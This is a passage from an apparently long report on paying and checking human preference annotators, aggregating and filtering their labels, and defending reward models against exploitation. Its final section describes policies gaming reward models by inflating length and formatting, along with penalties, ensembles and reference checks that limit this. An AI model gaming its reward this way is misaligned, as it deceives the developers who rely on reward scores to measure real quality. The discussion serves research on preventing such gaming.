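The result holds only if people do some careful work without being directly rewarded for it. If an annotator on a fixed wage would guess every label anyway, a piece rate can't make them less careful. The theory also predicts stronger performance pay for people who work from home, which fits poorly with hourly pay in labelling. In an office, a firm can limit what employees do besides their job, and Holmstrom and Milgrom treat such limits as a substitute for incentives. A labelling company that pays remote contractors by the hour has to rely on tracking software, which can record typing but not reading.

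### Piece rates where bad work is traceable

Piece rates can work very well when someone eventually discovers bad work and knows who did it. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) studied Safelite Glass, the largest installer of car windows in the United States. During 1994 and 1995, the company moved its installers from hourly wages to an average of $20 per window, but guaranteed them about $11 an hour, roughly what they had earned before.

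Lazear had monthly records for 3,707 Safelite installers over 19 months. Average output rose from 2.69 windows a day under hourly pay to 3.23 under piece rates. After he adjusted for the month and year, the rise was 0.36 on a logarithmic scale, or about 43%. The same worker's output rose by 0.20, or about 22%. Lazear reports these figures as 36% and 20%, and the version he published in 2000 gives the overall rise as 44%. He attributes much of the difference between the overall and same-worker increases to Safelite keeping and hiring more productive people. A given installer's pay rose by about 10%, so the labour cost per window fell.

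Safelite could protect quality because a badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon, and the company knows who installed it. The installer has to replace it unpaid and buy the new glass before taking any more paid jobs. Under another arrangement, the company gives the unpaid repair to a randomly chosen colleague in the same shop. Installers who cause too many repairs then face pressure from their colleagues to improve or leave.

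Nothing breaks when an annotator mislabels a preference pair, but a company could audit some pairs and make annotators redo, without pay, those on which an expert disagreed with them. On pairs that divide people 70% to 30%, like those in the earlier audit example, this would penalize careful annotators almost as much as those who guess. Careful annotators would have to redo 42% of the audited pairs, and those who guess would have to redo 50%.

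A piece rate could also attract different kinds of people to labelling than to installing windows. At Safelite, a fast installer whose windows broke would lose money, so the piece rate favoured people who were both fast and competent. A piece rate for labels attracts people who read quickly, but it appeals even more to people who label without reading.

### What bonuses did for online workers

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports that Mason and Watts found in 2009 that better-paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk completed more tasks but did not do them better. Mason and Watts suggested that workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, and so were no more motivated. They also found that a quota system produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

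Ho and colleagues tested quality bonuses in several experiments on the same marketplace. In one, 1,000 workers corrected a 500- to 700-word article to which the researchers had added 20 spelling errors. The base pay was 50 cents. Some workers could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers found, some received the extra dollar regardless, and the rest were offered no bonus.

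Workers found an average of 1.3 more errors whether the extra dollar was unconditional or depended on the quality of their work. The quality bonus cost the company less because only good work earned it. Workers cost an average of 97 cents each with the quality bonus, compared with $1.50 when everyone received the dollar. The company therefore spent about 36 cents in bonuses for each additional error found with the quality bonus, and 77 cents with the unconditional one.

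The unconditional dollar may have worked because workers thought they had to earn it. On Mechanical Turk, a client can reject a task and pay nothing, which also damages the worker's approval rating. When the researchers promised to pay anyone who found a single error, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer errors on average. Ho and colleagues therefore describe a worker as choosing the quality q that maximises

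base × P(base | q) + bonus × P(bonus | q) − cost(q)

The two probabilities are the worker's own beliefs about how likely each payment is. On this view, even a flat payment is partly a quality payment if workers fear losing it. The same is true of an hourly wage when contractors believe that poor work will end their access to tasks.

The researchers also varied the share of errors workers had to find to earn the bonus. Workers who had to find 25% of the errors others found did about as well as those who had to find 75%, although the evidence for an improvement over no bonus was weaker at 25%. Workers who had to find 100% did not clearly do better than those offered no bonus, possibly because some gave up.

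Workers whose target was "25%" of the errors that others found caught 1.9 more errors than workers whose target was "5", even though the article contained only 20 errors, so 25% was at most five. Ho and colleagues suggest that the first group may have expected to need more than five. This is weak support for vague standards in labelling, because every worker knew exactly what a spelling error was, and the only uncertainty was how many they had to find.

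A bonus also has to be large enough for people to notice. Offering 5 cents had little or no effect on proofreading, but across bonuses from nothing to a dollar, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more errors found. Most of the improvement came before the bonus reached a dollar. This may explain why an earlier experiment by Yin and colleagues found no difference between bonuses of 4 and 32 cents on a base of one cent. Even the smallest bonus was four times the base pay, and every group was offered one.

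Very small bonuses can make performance worse than no bonus at all. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered 50 questions from intelligence tests. A large enough bonus for correct answers improved their performance, but a tiny one reduced it.

### Tasks that respond to effort

The same dollar improved some kinds of work and not others:

| Task | Number of workers | Standard for the $1 bonus | Effect on quality |
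|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | 75% of the errors other workers found | 1.3 more errors found |
| Spotting differences between images | 800 invited | 80% of image pairs judged correctly | Better than any fixed payment |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | 90% of the words in one of two images | No significant change from 95.2% accuracy |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | 80%, 85% or 90% of the words in half the clips | No significant change from 75.4% accuracy |

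In the image task, workers judged whether the two pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. Those who received a $1 quality bonus did better than those who received a fixed $1.50, whether the client announced the bonus beforehand or gave it as a surprise.

Ho and colleagues say the pattern depends on whether effort improves the work. Among workers without a bonus, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more errors found in proofreading and 0.17 more correct answers in the image task. Time had no significant relationship with accuracy in either transcription task. Most of the handwriting was easy to read, which left little room for improvement. The accented speech left plenty of room, but people who couldn't make out a word apparently gained little by listening longer.

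One recommendation is that a company run a small pilot at fixed pay and plot time against quality before it introduces a bonus. The plot can mislead because conscientious annotators may take longer and also do better work for reasons other than the extra time. Randomly assigning annotators different amounts of time would show more directly how extra time affects quality.

Preference labelling probably includes some tasks that annotators can do better by taking more time and some that they can't. More time helps an annotator check whether an answer gets the risks of warfarin right, but it doesn't help one choose between two equally good greetings or judge a proof without the necessary knowledge. When annotators lack the knowledge for a task, a company would do better to spend the bonus money on training or on a different annotator. Poor preparation may be common. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's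 *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and it may have attracted workers with complaints.

None of the pay experiments on Mechanical Turk used preference pairs. The Prolific experiment with gold questions did, but it offered everyone the same bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

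### Experiments on pay for agreement

Some evidence supports paying workers according to one another's answers. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, by Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), compares social, financial and mixed incentives on Mechanical Turk. Workers answered most accurately when their pay depended on how well they predicted other workers' answers.

The experiment tested fourteen schemes, and most made little difference. Ho and colleagues report that four used quality bonuses or penalties, and of these only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers significantly improved on the control group. The other three may have failed because the amount at stake, 3 cents on a base payment of 30 cents, was too small to matter.

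*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* tested a bonus scheme called peer truth serum, designed to counter biases that many workers share. It reports that the scheme corrected these biases and raised accuracy by 80% in the best case.

Both studies measured accuracy, so they give only indirect support for paying annotators this way on preference pairs. Annotators comparing pairs can agree because they used the same chatbot or because some hid an unusual preference.

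### How much a careless label is worth

A piece rate might still be worthwhile if the additional labels made up for the lower attention. In the attention-rate model, the share of labels favouring the more popular answer exceeds one half by η(p − ½) on average. With N labels on a close pair, the standard error of that share is about 1/(2√N). Dividing the first quantity by the second and squaring gives a measure of the total evidence about which answer people prefer:

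4 · N · η² · (p − ½)²

The total evidence is proportional to the number of labels and to the square of the annotators' attention. If a piece rate doubles output and halves attention, the company ends up with half as much evidence (2 × ¼). For a pair where 70% of people prefer the same answer, about 25 labels from fully attentive annotators put the result two standard errors from a tie. With half the attention, it takes about 100.

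Suppose it takes five minutes to read and judge a pair and 30 seconds to guess. At $2.50 per label:

| | Reads every pair | Reads half the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per hour | 12 | 21.8 |
| Annotator's pay per hour | $30 | $54.55 |
| Evidence per hour, in careful labels | 12 | 5.5 |
| Cost of the evidence in one careful label | $2.50 | $10 |

An annotator who guesses half the labels earns 82% more per hour but gives the company 55% less evidence per hour. In the model, guessing never increases the evidence gathered per hour, as long as reading a pair takes at least as long as guessing. Guessing reduces the time per label at most in proportion to the share of pairs skipped, while the average evidence per label falls with the square of the share read.

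A proportionally smaller loss of attention can cancel a large gain in output. If piece rates raised an annotator's output by 43%, as they did at Safelite, the total evidence would still fall if attention dropped from 0.80 to below about 0.67. The higher output would be obvious immediately, but an audit on close pairs would need a very large sample to detect that drop in attention.

The η² rule is an approximation for close pairs. Halving attention removes 75% of the information each label carries about the percentage of people who prefer an answer when the pair is close, but about 89% when 90% of people prefer the same answer. However, it takes fewer labels to identify the more popular answer in a lopsided pair, so the company may be able to tolerate the loss.

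### What twice as many comparisons add

More evidence about individual pairs doesn't translate directly into a better policy. In the scaling law proposed by Aouad and colleagues, the attainable gain grows as √log M when the number of comparisons M is the limit. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons then raises the gain by a factor of

√(log 200,000 / log 100,000) ≈ 1.03

or about 3%. Starting from 1,000 comparisons, doubling would add about 5%. These percentages come from the pure law. The lines that the researchers fitted to their experiments also have a free constant, which can make the measured percentages larger or smaller.

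The slow growth weakens the case for buying more labels, but it also limits the harm from random carelessness. Suppose a company can buy either 100,000 careful labels or 200,000 labels made with half the attention. By the η² rule, the larger set provides as much evidence as 50,000 careful labels. Under the pure scaling law, its attainable gain would be only about 3% lower than that of the 100,000 careful labels.

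The law doesn't establish how many careless labels can replace one careful label, so trading them in this way is an assumption. The law also describes the best result the data can support, and ordinary training may fall further short of that result when labels are noisy.

If the exchange rate is roughly right, paying by volume can cost less. The 100,000 careful labels would cost $250,000 at $2.50 each, while 200,000 half-attentive labels would cost $120,000 if they were 60 cents each. A company might accept a 3% smaller gain to save $130,000, particularly if it could use the money to collect pairs on subjects its data didn't cover.

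Another argument for paying by volume is that more labels can cover more kinds of prompts. A careful label on a pair about tax law may teach the reward model nothing about condolence letters. If labels carry over poorly from one prompt to another, a hasty label on a new kind of prompt can help more than a careful label on a familiar one. Volume also matters more when a company is just starting and has too few comparisons to train a useful reward model.

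All of this assumes that careless errors are independent. If annotators share a habit, such as choosing the longer answer, more labels only reinforce it. The company then has to pay for careful reading, based on a quality score that can detect the habit.

### Choosing a form of pay

The five main forms of pay reward different things and leave different openings for gaming:

| Form of pay | What it rewards | How annotators can game it | What checking requires | Who bears the risk | Evidence |
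|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | Finished items | Guess, rush or copy a chatbot | A count, plus separate quality checks | Annotators lose on slow items, the company on bad labels | Large output gains at a firm with traceable defects |
| Hourly pay | Recorded time | Let the clock run | Time tracking, plus separate quality checks | The company pays for slow work, but annotators often bear unpaid waits | Theory favours it when quality is hard to measure; lower output than piece rates at the same firm |
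| Threshold bonus | Passing a quality test | Recognise the test questions, or ease off just above the pass mark | Gold questions, audits or repeated items | Careful annotators can miss the bonus by bad luck | Better proofreading and image comparison, no clear effect on transcription |
| Linear quality pay | Every point of the quality score | Use a consistent habit that raises the score | The same checks as a threshold bonus | Annotators' pay varies with chance | Mathematical models and calculations on preference data |
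| Agreement pay | Matching or predicting other annotators | Copy a shared source or report the popular view | At least two labels per scored item | Annotators with unusual taste lose | Better accuracy in some experiments on other tasks |

Hourly pay removes the reward for hurrying only if the company pays for the hours that careful work takes. More than half of the surveyed workers whose tasks had estimated times told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the times were often too short for accurate work.

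Unpaid waiting also makes hourly pay lower than it looks. Two thirds of the workers in the survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. At the survey's medians of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week, three unpaid hours reduce the effective wage to about $13.60 an hour, and eight reduce it to about $11.75.

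A company can also let annotators skip questions instead of guessing. Suppose a gold question pays 3 cents for a correct answer, deducts 7 cents for a wrong one and pays nothing for a skip. An annotator who doesn't mind risk will answer only when at least 70% sure, because at 70% the expected gain (0.7 × 3) equals the expected loss (0.3 × 7). On preference pairs, however, the annotator has to be sure of the company's answer and not just of their own opinion. The rule therefore suits pairs where careful people nearly all agree, since on close calls it would teach people with unusual taste to skip.

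The company can use different forms of pay for different kinds of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put tasks that are easy to measure into one job and tasks that are hard to measure into another, with stronger incentives in the first. A labelling company could pay by the piece for programming problems that a computer can check, and by the hour for comparing letters of condolence. If the same person did both under one contract, the piece rate for the programs would draw time away from the letters.

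## Filtering and weighting labels after collection

After a company has collected its labels, it can still choose which ones to keep, how much weight to give each annotator, and how much any single label should influence the reward model. It can no longer use pay to make the labeling more careful.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for measuring how often people make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true entries. The method alternates between estimating the true labels and each person's error rates. It later did better than conditioning at spotting annotators who had copied GPT-3.5.

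Suppose annotators A, B and C each check the same 100 chatbot answers for factual errors:

| Who agrees | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| All three | 47 |
| B and C, against A | 11 |
| A and C, against B | 21 |
| A and B, against C | 21 |

The method then works as follows:

1. Guess the true labels by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from those guesses. A matches the majority on 89 answers, and B and C match it on 79 each.
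3. Give each annotator's vote a weight of log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). A's vote now counts 2.1 and the others count 1.3 each. When A stands alone, B and C still outweigh A, but the chance that A is right is 36%.
4. Estimate the accuracies again, counting each guess by its probability. A now gets credit for 36% of a match on each of the 11 answers where A stood alone.
5. Repeat until the estimates stop changing.

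| | A's accuracy | B's and C's accuracy | Chance A is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| After 1 round | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| After 3 rounds | 89% | 73% | 53% |
| After 10 rounds | 91% | 72% | 62% |
| Final estimate | 95% | 70% | 78% |

By the end, A's vote outweighs the other two combined, so the method's label always matches A's. The counts in the example are what annotators with true accuracies of 95%, 70% and 70% would produce on average. The method therefore recovers the accuracies without an answer key, and its labels are right 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the majority vote.

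The example gives each annotator a single accuracy. The full method estimates a separate rate for each true label. For yes/no labels, *SkillAggregation* (2024) gives the two updates as

rate of "yes" when the truth is yes = Σ qₙbₙ / Σ qₙ

rate of "no" when the truth is no = Σ (1 − qₙ)(1 − bₙ) / Σ (1 − qₙ)

Here qₙ is the current probability that the true label for item n is yes, and bₙ is 1 if the annotator said yes and 0 otherwise. Someone who says "no error" every time has a rate of 1 on correct answers and 0 on flawed ones, so that person's labels have no effect on qₙ.

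Dawid and Skene call their algorithm "slow but sure", and in the example it needs dozens of rounds to settle. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) questions whether it is sure, because the estimation problem is nonconvex and it is generally hard to say how good the final solution will be.

### When annotators share a source

The method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently of one another, given the true label. Under that assumption, a weighted vote with accurate weights is the best possible rule, according to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026).

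Now suppose that B and C both copy a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, while A still works honestly and is right 95% of the time. B and C agree on all 100 answers, and A agrees with them on 68. The majority vote always matches the copiers' answer, so the final labels are the chatbot's. The method estimates the copiers' accuracy at 100% and A's at 68%, and further rounds don't change these estimates. A company that used them to decide whom to keep would dismiss A.

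One precaution is to start from known answers instead of a majority vote. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) did this when it combined labels from two language models, using 400 human labels to set the starting error rates. This isn't enough in the copying example. Even if the method starts with the correct accuracies, its estimate of the chance that A is right when no other annotator agrees falls from 78% to 58% after one round and 26% after two, because the copiers' constant agreement raises their estimated accuracy. The company would have to hold the known answers fixed in every round and have enough of them to outweigh the agreement. If it knows who is copying, it can instead count the copiers as one annotator.

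Annotators who use different chatbots may still make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested the best language model from each of seven model families and found that together they were worth about 1.9 independent votes. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Dawid and Skene's method got 70.7% of the labels right, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. On the other three datasets, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other.

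### Training on labels that may be wrong

Many preference pairs have only one label, so a weighted vote is impossible. Liu, Wang and colleagues list three fixes that researchers apply during training instead: label smoothing, robust loss functions and filtering.

Label smoothing treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε instead of certainty. If Δ is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, and σ(Δ) is the Bradley-Terry probability of the label, the loss for one pair becomes

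−(1 − ε) · log σ(Δ) − ε · log σ(−Δ)

When ε is 0.1, this loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2 points. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a reward model with enough parameters can learn a very large gap from one mistaken label. But smoothing also shrinks correct gaps. In the warfarin example, annotators who guessed on 20% of pairs had already reduced the gap from 2.2 points to 1.5, and smoothing would reduce it further, to 1.1.

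A robust loss can correct for the guessing by building the error rate into the prediction:

−log((1 − ε) · σ(Δ) + ε · σ(−Δ))

Guessing on 20% of pairs makes 10% of labels wrong in addition to honest disagreement, so ε is 0.1. With that value, the loss restores the warfarin gap to 2.2. It also limits the influence of labels that look wrong. If the reward model gives a label only a 1% chance of being right, that label affects the scores less than a tenth as much as it would under the ordinary loss.

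Both formulas assume that errors are random. In the earlier example, annotators chose the longer answer on the 30% of pairs they didn't read, which gave the longer answer a lead of 0.04 points. The robust loss, set for a 30% guessing rate, increases that lead to 0.06 because it treats the habit as a real preference that noise has weakened.

When an existing reward model assigns a low probability to a pair's label, a confidence filter removes the pair or reverses the label. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the reward model is.

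### How Skywork cut 40 million pairs to 26 million

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of such filtering. Researchers at the company Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or answers written by language models. The researchers kept 26 million pairs.

Human annotators worked only on the first stage, which had eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Language models described each pair's task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer needed. The annotators then checked these descriptions and chose the better answer for some of the pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and could consult chatbots, but they were not allowed to let a chatbot make the decision.

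In each round, the researchers tested the current reward model against the human labels. For each pair it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. For pairs it got right, they retrieved fewer when it was more confident. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. Each human label therefore led to more new labels where the reward model was weakest.

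The second stage used no new human labels. The researchers trained a separate "gold" reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. They kept a pair if its original label matched this model's prediction and either the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage or the language models' judgement.

Fewer than 20 annotators did the human labeling over about nine months. At the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, they would have produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than half a percent of the number of pairs kept. Each label cost between 10 and 70 cents.

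To measure what curation added, Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models on different versions of the same growing pool and averaged their benchmark scores:

| Training data | Score at the start | Score after eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated pairs | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus rejected pairs with labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

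Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the starting model. But 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion parameters. The scaling law by Aouad and colleagues predicts small gains from extra volume, but not gains this close to zero. Systematic labeling errors would explain the difference, though the experiment doesn't test this.

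Another comparison is relevant to how companies should use annotators' time. Their curation raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 with the descriptions, and by 3.2 with the full protocol of searches and tools. The three sets of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points on their own, so the smallest gain may be due to chance, but the largest is not. Many data companies forbid chatbots, but here supervised help of the same kind appears to have made human labels more useful.

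Language models helped people or programs label most of the benchmarks, which could favour data filtered by language models. Two results suggest that the gains are real. In a human test, the best 8-billion-parameter reward model matched people's choices 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The curated data also led to better policies. A small Llama model averaged 40.9 on four tests of chatbot quality when trained against the new reward model, compared with 34.4 when trained against an older reward model more than three times as large.

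### Does a filter keep its own mistakes?

A filter built on a reward model keeps the labels that share the model's errors. The length-biased reward model from the earlier example favours the longer answer in every pair. A filter that kept only the labels matching that model's preferences would keep about 65% of them, all favouring the longer answer. A reward model trained on those labels would get no evidence from them that quality matters.

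Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested for this problem by asking people to judge samples of the pairs that different filters had kept or reversed:

| Reward model used as filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older public models combined | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

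The objection largely holds for the older models. Four in ten of the labels they reversed had been right. Combining the two models did not help, presumably because they had similar flaws. The filter became reliable only when it included a model trained on labels that people had checked carefully.

Even labels with 86% agreement could be systematically biased. The hard section of RM-Bench tests for bias towards style more directly, because the worse answer there has the more attractive style. The older reward models in the comparison scored between 42% and 63% on this section, while the best model trained on the 26 million filtered pairs scored 86.5%. This is good evidence that the filter reduced the bias towards style, but not that it reduced biases the human annotators themselves shared.

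### What happens to minority preferences

Filters can also remove honest disagreement. If 70% of careful annotators prefer the shorter answer, a filter that keeps only labels matching the predicted winner will discard the other 30%. The remaining labels are unanimous, so the reward model can't learn whether the preference was mild or overwhelming. Dawid and Skene's method may estimate that an annotator whose taste differs from the majority's is only 30% accurate. It then gives that person's votes negative weight, counting each label as evidence for the other answer.

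Liu, Zeng and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They say their guidelines may miss minority preferences and that not every discarded pair was wrong or useless. They partly defend their approach by arguing that most of the data depended little on taste, since the language models classed about three quarters of the pairs as objective. They also noticed in early experiments that mixing opposite preferences led reward models to learn irrelevant features such as formatting, but they did not study this closely enough to include it in their main results.

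The descriptions suggest that a company could compromise by filtering strictly where a pair has a checkable answer and keeping all careful labels where people reasonably differ. Liu, Zeng and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest personalised reward models as another way to represent conflicting tastes.

### Annotators who want to steer the model

The annotators discussed so far want to save effort or earn more. Others may care about what the finished model does, and they will read every pair closely but exaggerate their preferences to influence it.

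Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two annotators and two possible answers. Suppose the first annotator cares only about detail and the second only about warmth:

| | Detail | Warmth | Total value to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Answer b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

If both label honestly, an algorithm that maximises total reward chooses answer a, and the first annotator gets a value of 1/2. Suppose the first annotator instead labels as if warmth lowered an answer's value by as much as detail raises it. Answer a then appears to be worth 0 to the first annotator and 1/2 to the second, a total of 1/2. The total for answer b is still 3/4, so the algorithm chooses b. The first annotator's true value rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and the second's falls from 1/2 to 0, which lowers their combined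 value from 1 to 3/4.

In the worst case, one such annotator can ruin the result for everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case where the annotator exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about, and the algorithm no longer selects an answer that all the other annotators value highly.

An algorithm is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof algorithm with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value in the worst case. The proof treats answers as candidates in an election. By a theorem from the 1970s, a voting rule that can elect at least three candidates and that nobody can manipulate must follow one fixed voter. With ten annotators, that voter's favourite may be worth 1 to the voter and nothing to the rest, while another answer is worth almost 1 to all ten. Neither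 choosing at random nor collecting more labels improves the bound.

The researchers get around the theorem by restricting the problem to cases where the policy can adjust each feature independently. This rules out the trade-off in the example, because giving more detail never requires less warmth. Their algorithm then estimates how much each annotator values each feature and takes the median. Suppose three annotators value warmth at 0, 1 and 1. The first could pull the average below zero and make the policy cold by reporting −3, but the median would stay at 1.

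Because the estimates come from a limited number of labels, the algorithm also considers the range of values consistent with each person's labels and picks the policy with the best worst case. Estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie, which shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of pairs each annotator labels. If annotators are honest, the loss in average value is at most of the order of

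√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

provided that the labelled pairs cover the relevant answers well. The first term is the price of using a median instead of an average, and it falls as the company adds annotators. But the second term grows with k. Four times as many annotators halve the first term, and each would have to label 16 times as many pairs to stop the second from growing. These are upper bounds, so actual losses could be much smaller. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs, not a measurement of how often annotators try to steer a model.

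### Learning whom to trust over time

A company that keeps working with the same people can also check their judgements against later events. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, assume that each annotator reports a probability that users will prefer one answer to another. The company trains on the weighted average of these reports, sees which answers its customers actually prefer, and updates each annotator's weight:

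new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The number α sets how quickly errors reduce an annotator's influence. Under this rule, annotators who want the most influence should report what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they exaggerate to 100%. With five annotators and 100 weekly rounds, the recommended α is about 0.12, and an honest annotator with such beliefs ends up with about three times the weight of one who always exaggerates.

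Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, the company's total error minus that of the best single annotator. Under their rule, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds at least halves the bound on average regret per round. A plain average doesn't use past rounds to identify the most accurate annotator, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

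Hao and Duan also find that the median fails, which seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, but the two papers make different assumptions about what annotators want. Hao and Duan assume that each annotator wants the company to adopt their own report, so under a median rule everyone reports whatever number they expect others to report. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that annotators care about the resulting policy, so they gain nothing just from being the median. A company would need to know which motive was more common before choosing a rule.

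Hao and Duan's simulations used randomly generated preferences, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how real annotators would behave. The method also requires data on what customers prefer in each pair, which is expensive to collect and can be biased. If customers reward flattery, as ChatGPT's users may have done with the withdrawn GPT-4o update, the annotators who predict that preference best will gain the most influence over the model.

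## Making reward models harder to exploit

Even a reward model trained on carefully filtered labels has some errors, and optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that the model scores too highly. A developer can restrict the optimisation or change the scores that guide it.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested several defences under the same conditions. They trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, and used the average of two larger reward models as the reference. Two other language models then judged how often the trained policy's answers beat the ones it wrote before reinforcement learning:

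| Defence added to a KL penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Penalty for length | 60.4% |
| Lower of two reward models' scores | 61.4% |
| Reference checks 2% of answers, large penalty | 67.2% |
| Reference checks 5% of answers, no penalty | 68.0% |
| Reference checks 20% of answers, small penalty | 71.4% |
| Reference checks answers on which two reward models disagree | 73.1% |

Each figure averages only two or three training runs, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

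### Limiting KL and stopping early

With the KL penalty alone, the reference score levelled off while the reward model's score kept rising. Wang, Du and colleagues measure the mismatch with a quantity that can be called the unsupported share:

1 − (gain in reference score) / (gain in reward model's score)

The share of the gain that was missing from the reference score ended between 41% and 66% across four combinations of policy and reward model. This share is 0% when the reference score reflects the whole gain and exceeds 100% when true quality falls. In one run, the reference score peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat, so stopping at the peak would have saved computing time but hardly improved quality. The penalty probably prevented a worse result. In single trial runs, the reference score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak when the penalty weight β was 0.001, and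 by at most 0.007 when β was 0.01 or 0.05.

A KL penalty has little effect early in training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues planted biases in reward models and also trained policies against one that overvalued formatting, using three values of β, the penalty's coefficient. During the first 30 steps, formatting grew at about the same rate at all three values. It eventually rose by 7.4 headers and list markers per answer when β was 0.0025, and by 3.9 when β was 0.01. The exact solution of the training objective implies that quadrupling β should reduce the rise to a quarter, but the rise fell only to about half. The researchers suggest that training itself also limits how far the policy moves, as if β were 0.003 to 0.007 higher. That explanation did not hold when they lowered the reward for formatting instead.

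The penalty also holds back useful changes, and in experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton it did not raise the peak in true quality. To stop training at that peak, a developer needs a measure of quality that the policy isn't being trained to raise.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. The developer can use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for differences between the scores. The last two are pessimistic because they give a low score to an answer when the models' scores differ.

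Suppose three reward models each have a 10% chance of overrating a particular bad answer. If their errors are independent, all three overrate it only 0.1% of the time, so using the lowest of the three scores nearly always avoids the error. If they learned the same error from the same labels, all three overrate it 10% of the time, and using the lowest score gives no protection.

Pessimism has some theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that optimising a policy against a pessimistic version of a fitted reward can succeed where optimising against the ordinary version fails, provided that the data cover the right answers. In the same year, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* proposed ensembles as a practical defence. Eisenstein and colleagues then found, in *Helping or Herding?*, that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate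 it, partly because reward models that share pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) make similar errors.

Wang, Du and colleagues therefore combined reward models from two families, Qwen and Llama, and used the lower of the two scores. This worked less well than using no ensemble. Answers grew from about 218 tokens before training to 728. Neither reward model could check facts, and the Llama one had rewarded long answers when used alone, which may explain the result. The test had only two reward models, so the result may not apply to larger ensembles.

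### Removing length and style from the reward

The simplest correction for length bias subtracts points for each extra word. Another method gives the reward model a separate output for length, and the developer leaves that output out when training the policy. Researchers have also tried adding altered answers to the training data so that style no longer predicts the label.

In the comparison above, the length penalty shortened answers to 152 tokens but gave the lowest win rate. One problem is that longer answers sometimes contain useful detail. For this family of policies, the reference score rose slightly with length.

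Wang, Du and colleagues estimated that length explained only 14% to 30% of the growth in unsupported reward, the amount by which the reward model's score exceeds the reference's. They then used eight automatic rewrites to remove features such as formatting, repeated sentences and disclaimers, and estimated that these features explained 6% to 30%. Even if the two estimates didn't overlap, about half or more of the unsupported reward would remain unexplained.

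Correcting one feature at a time can also miss how features combine. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues deleted headers and bold text from answers, the reward fell by 0.174 standard deviations. Deleting only the list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting all three lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. The reward model apparently gave higher scores to answers with some formatting, largely regardless of the kind, so a policy penalised for headers could keep most of the reward by using lists.

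### Checking the policy's current answers

In the four-round experiment by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, collecting new labels on the policy's own answers and refitting the reward model reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it.

A developer can instead leave the reward model alone and correct individual scores during training. In the random checks in the table, Wang, Du and colleagues selected a share p of the policy's training answers and replaced each one's score with

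reference score − F · max(0, gap − τ)

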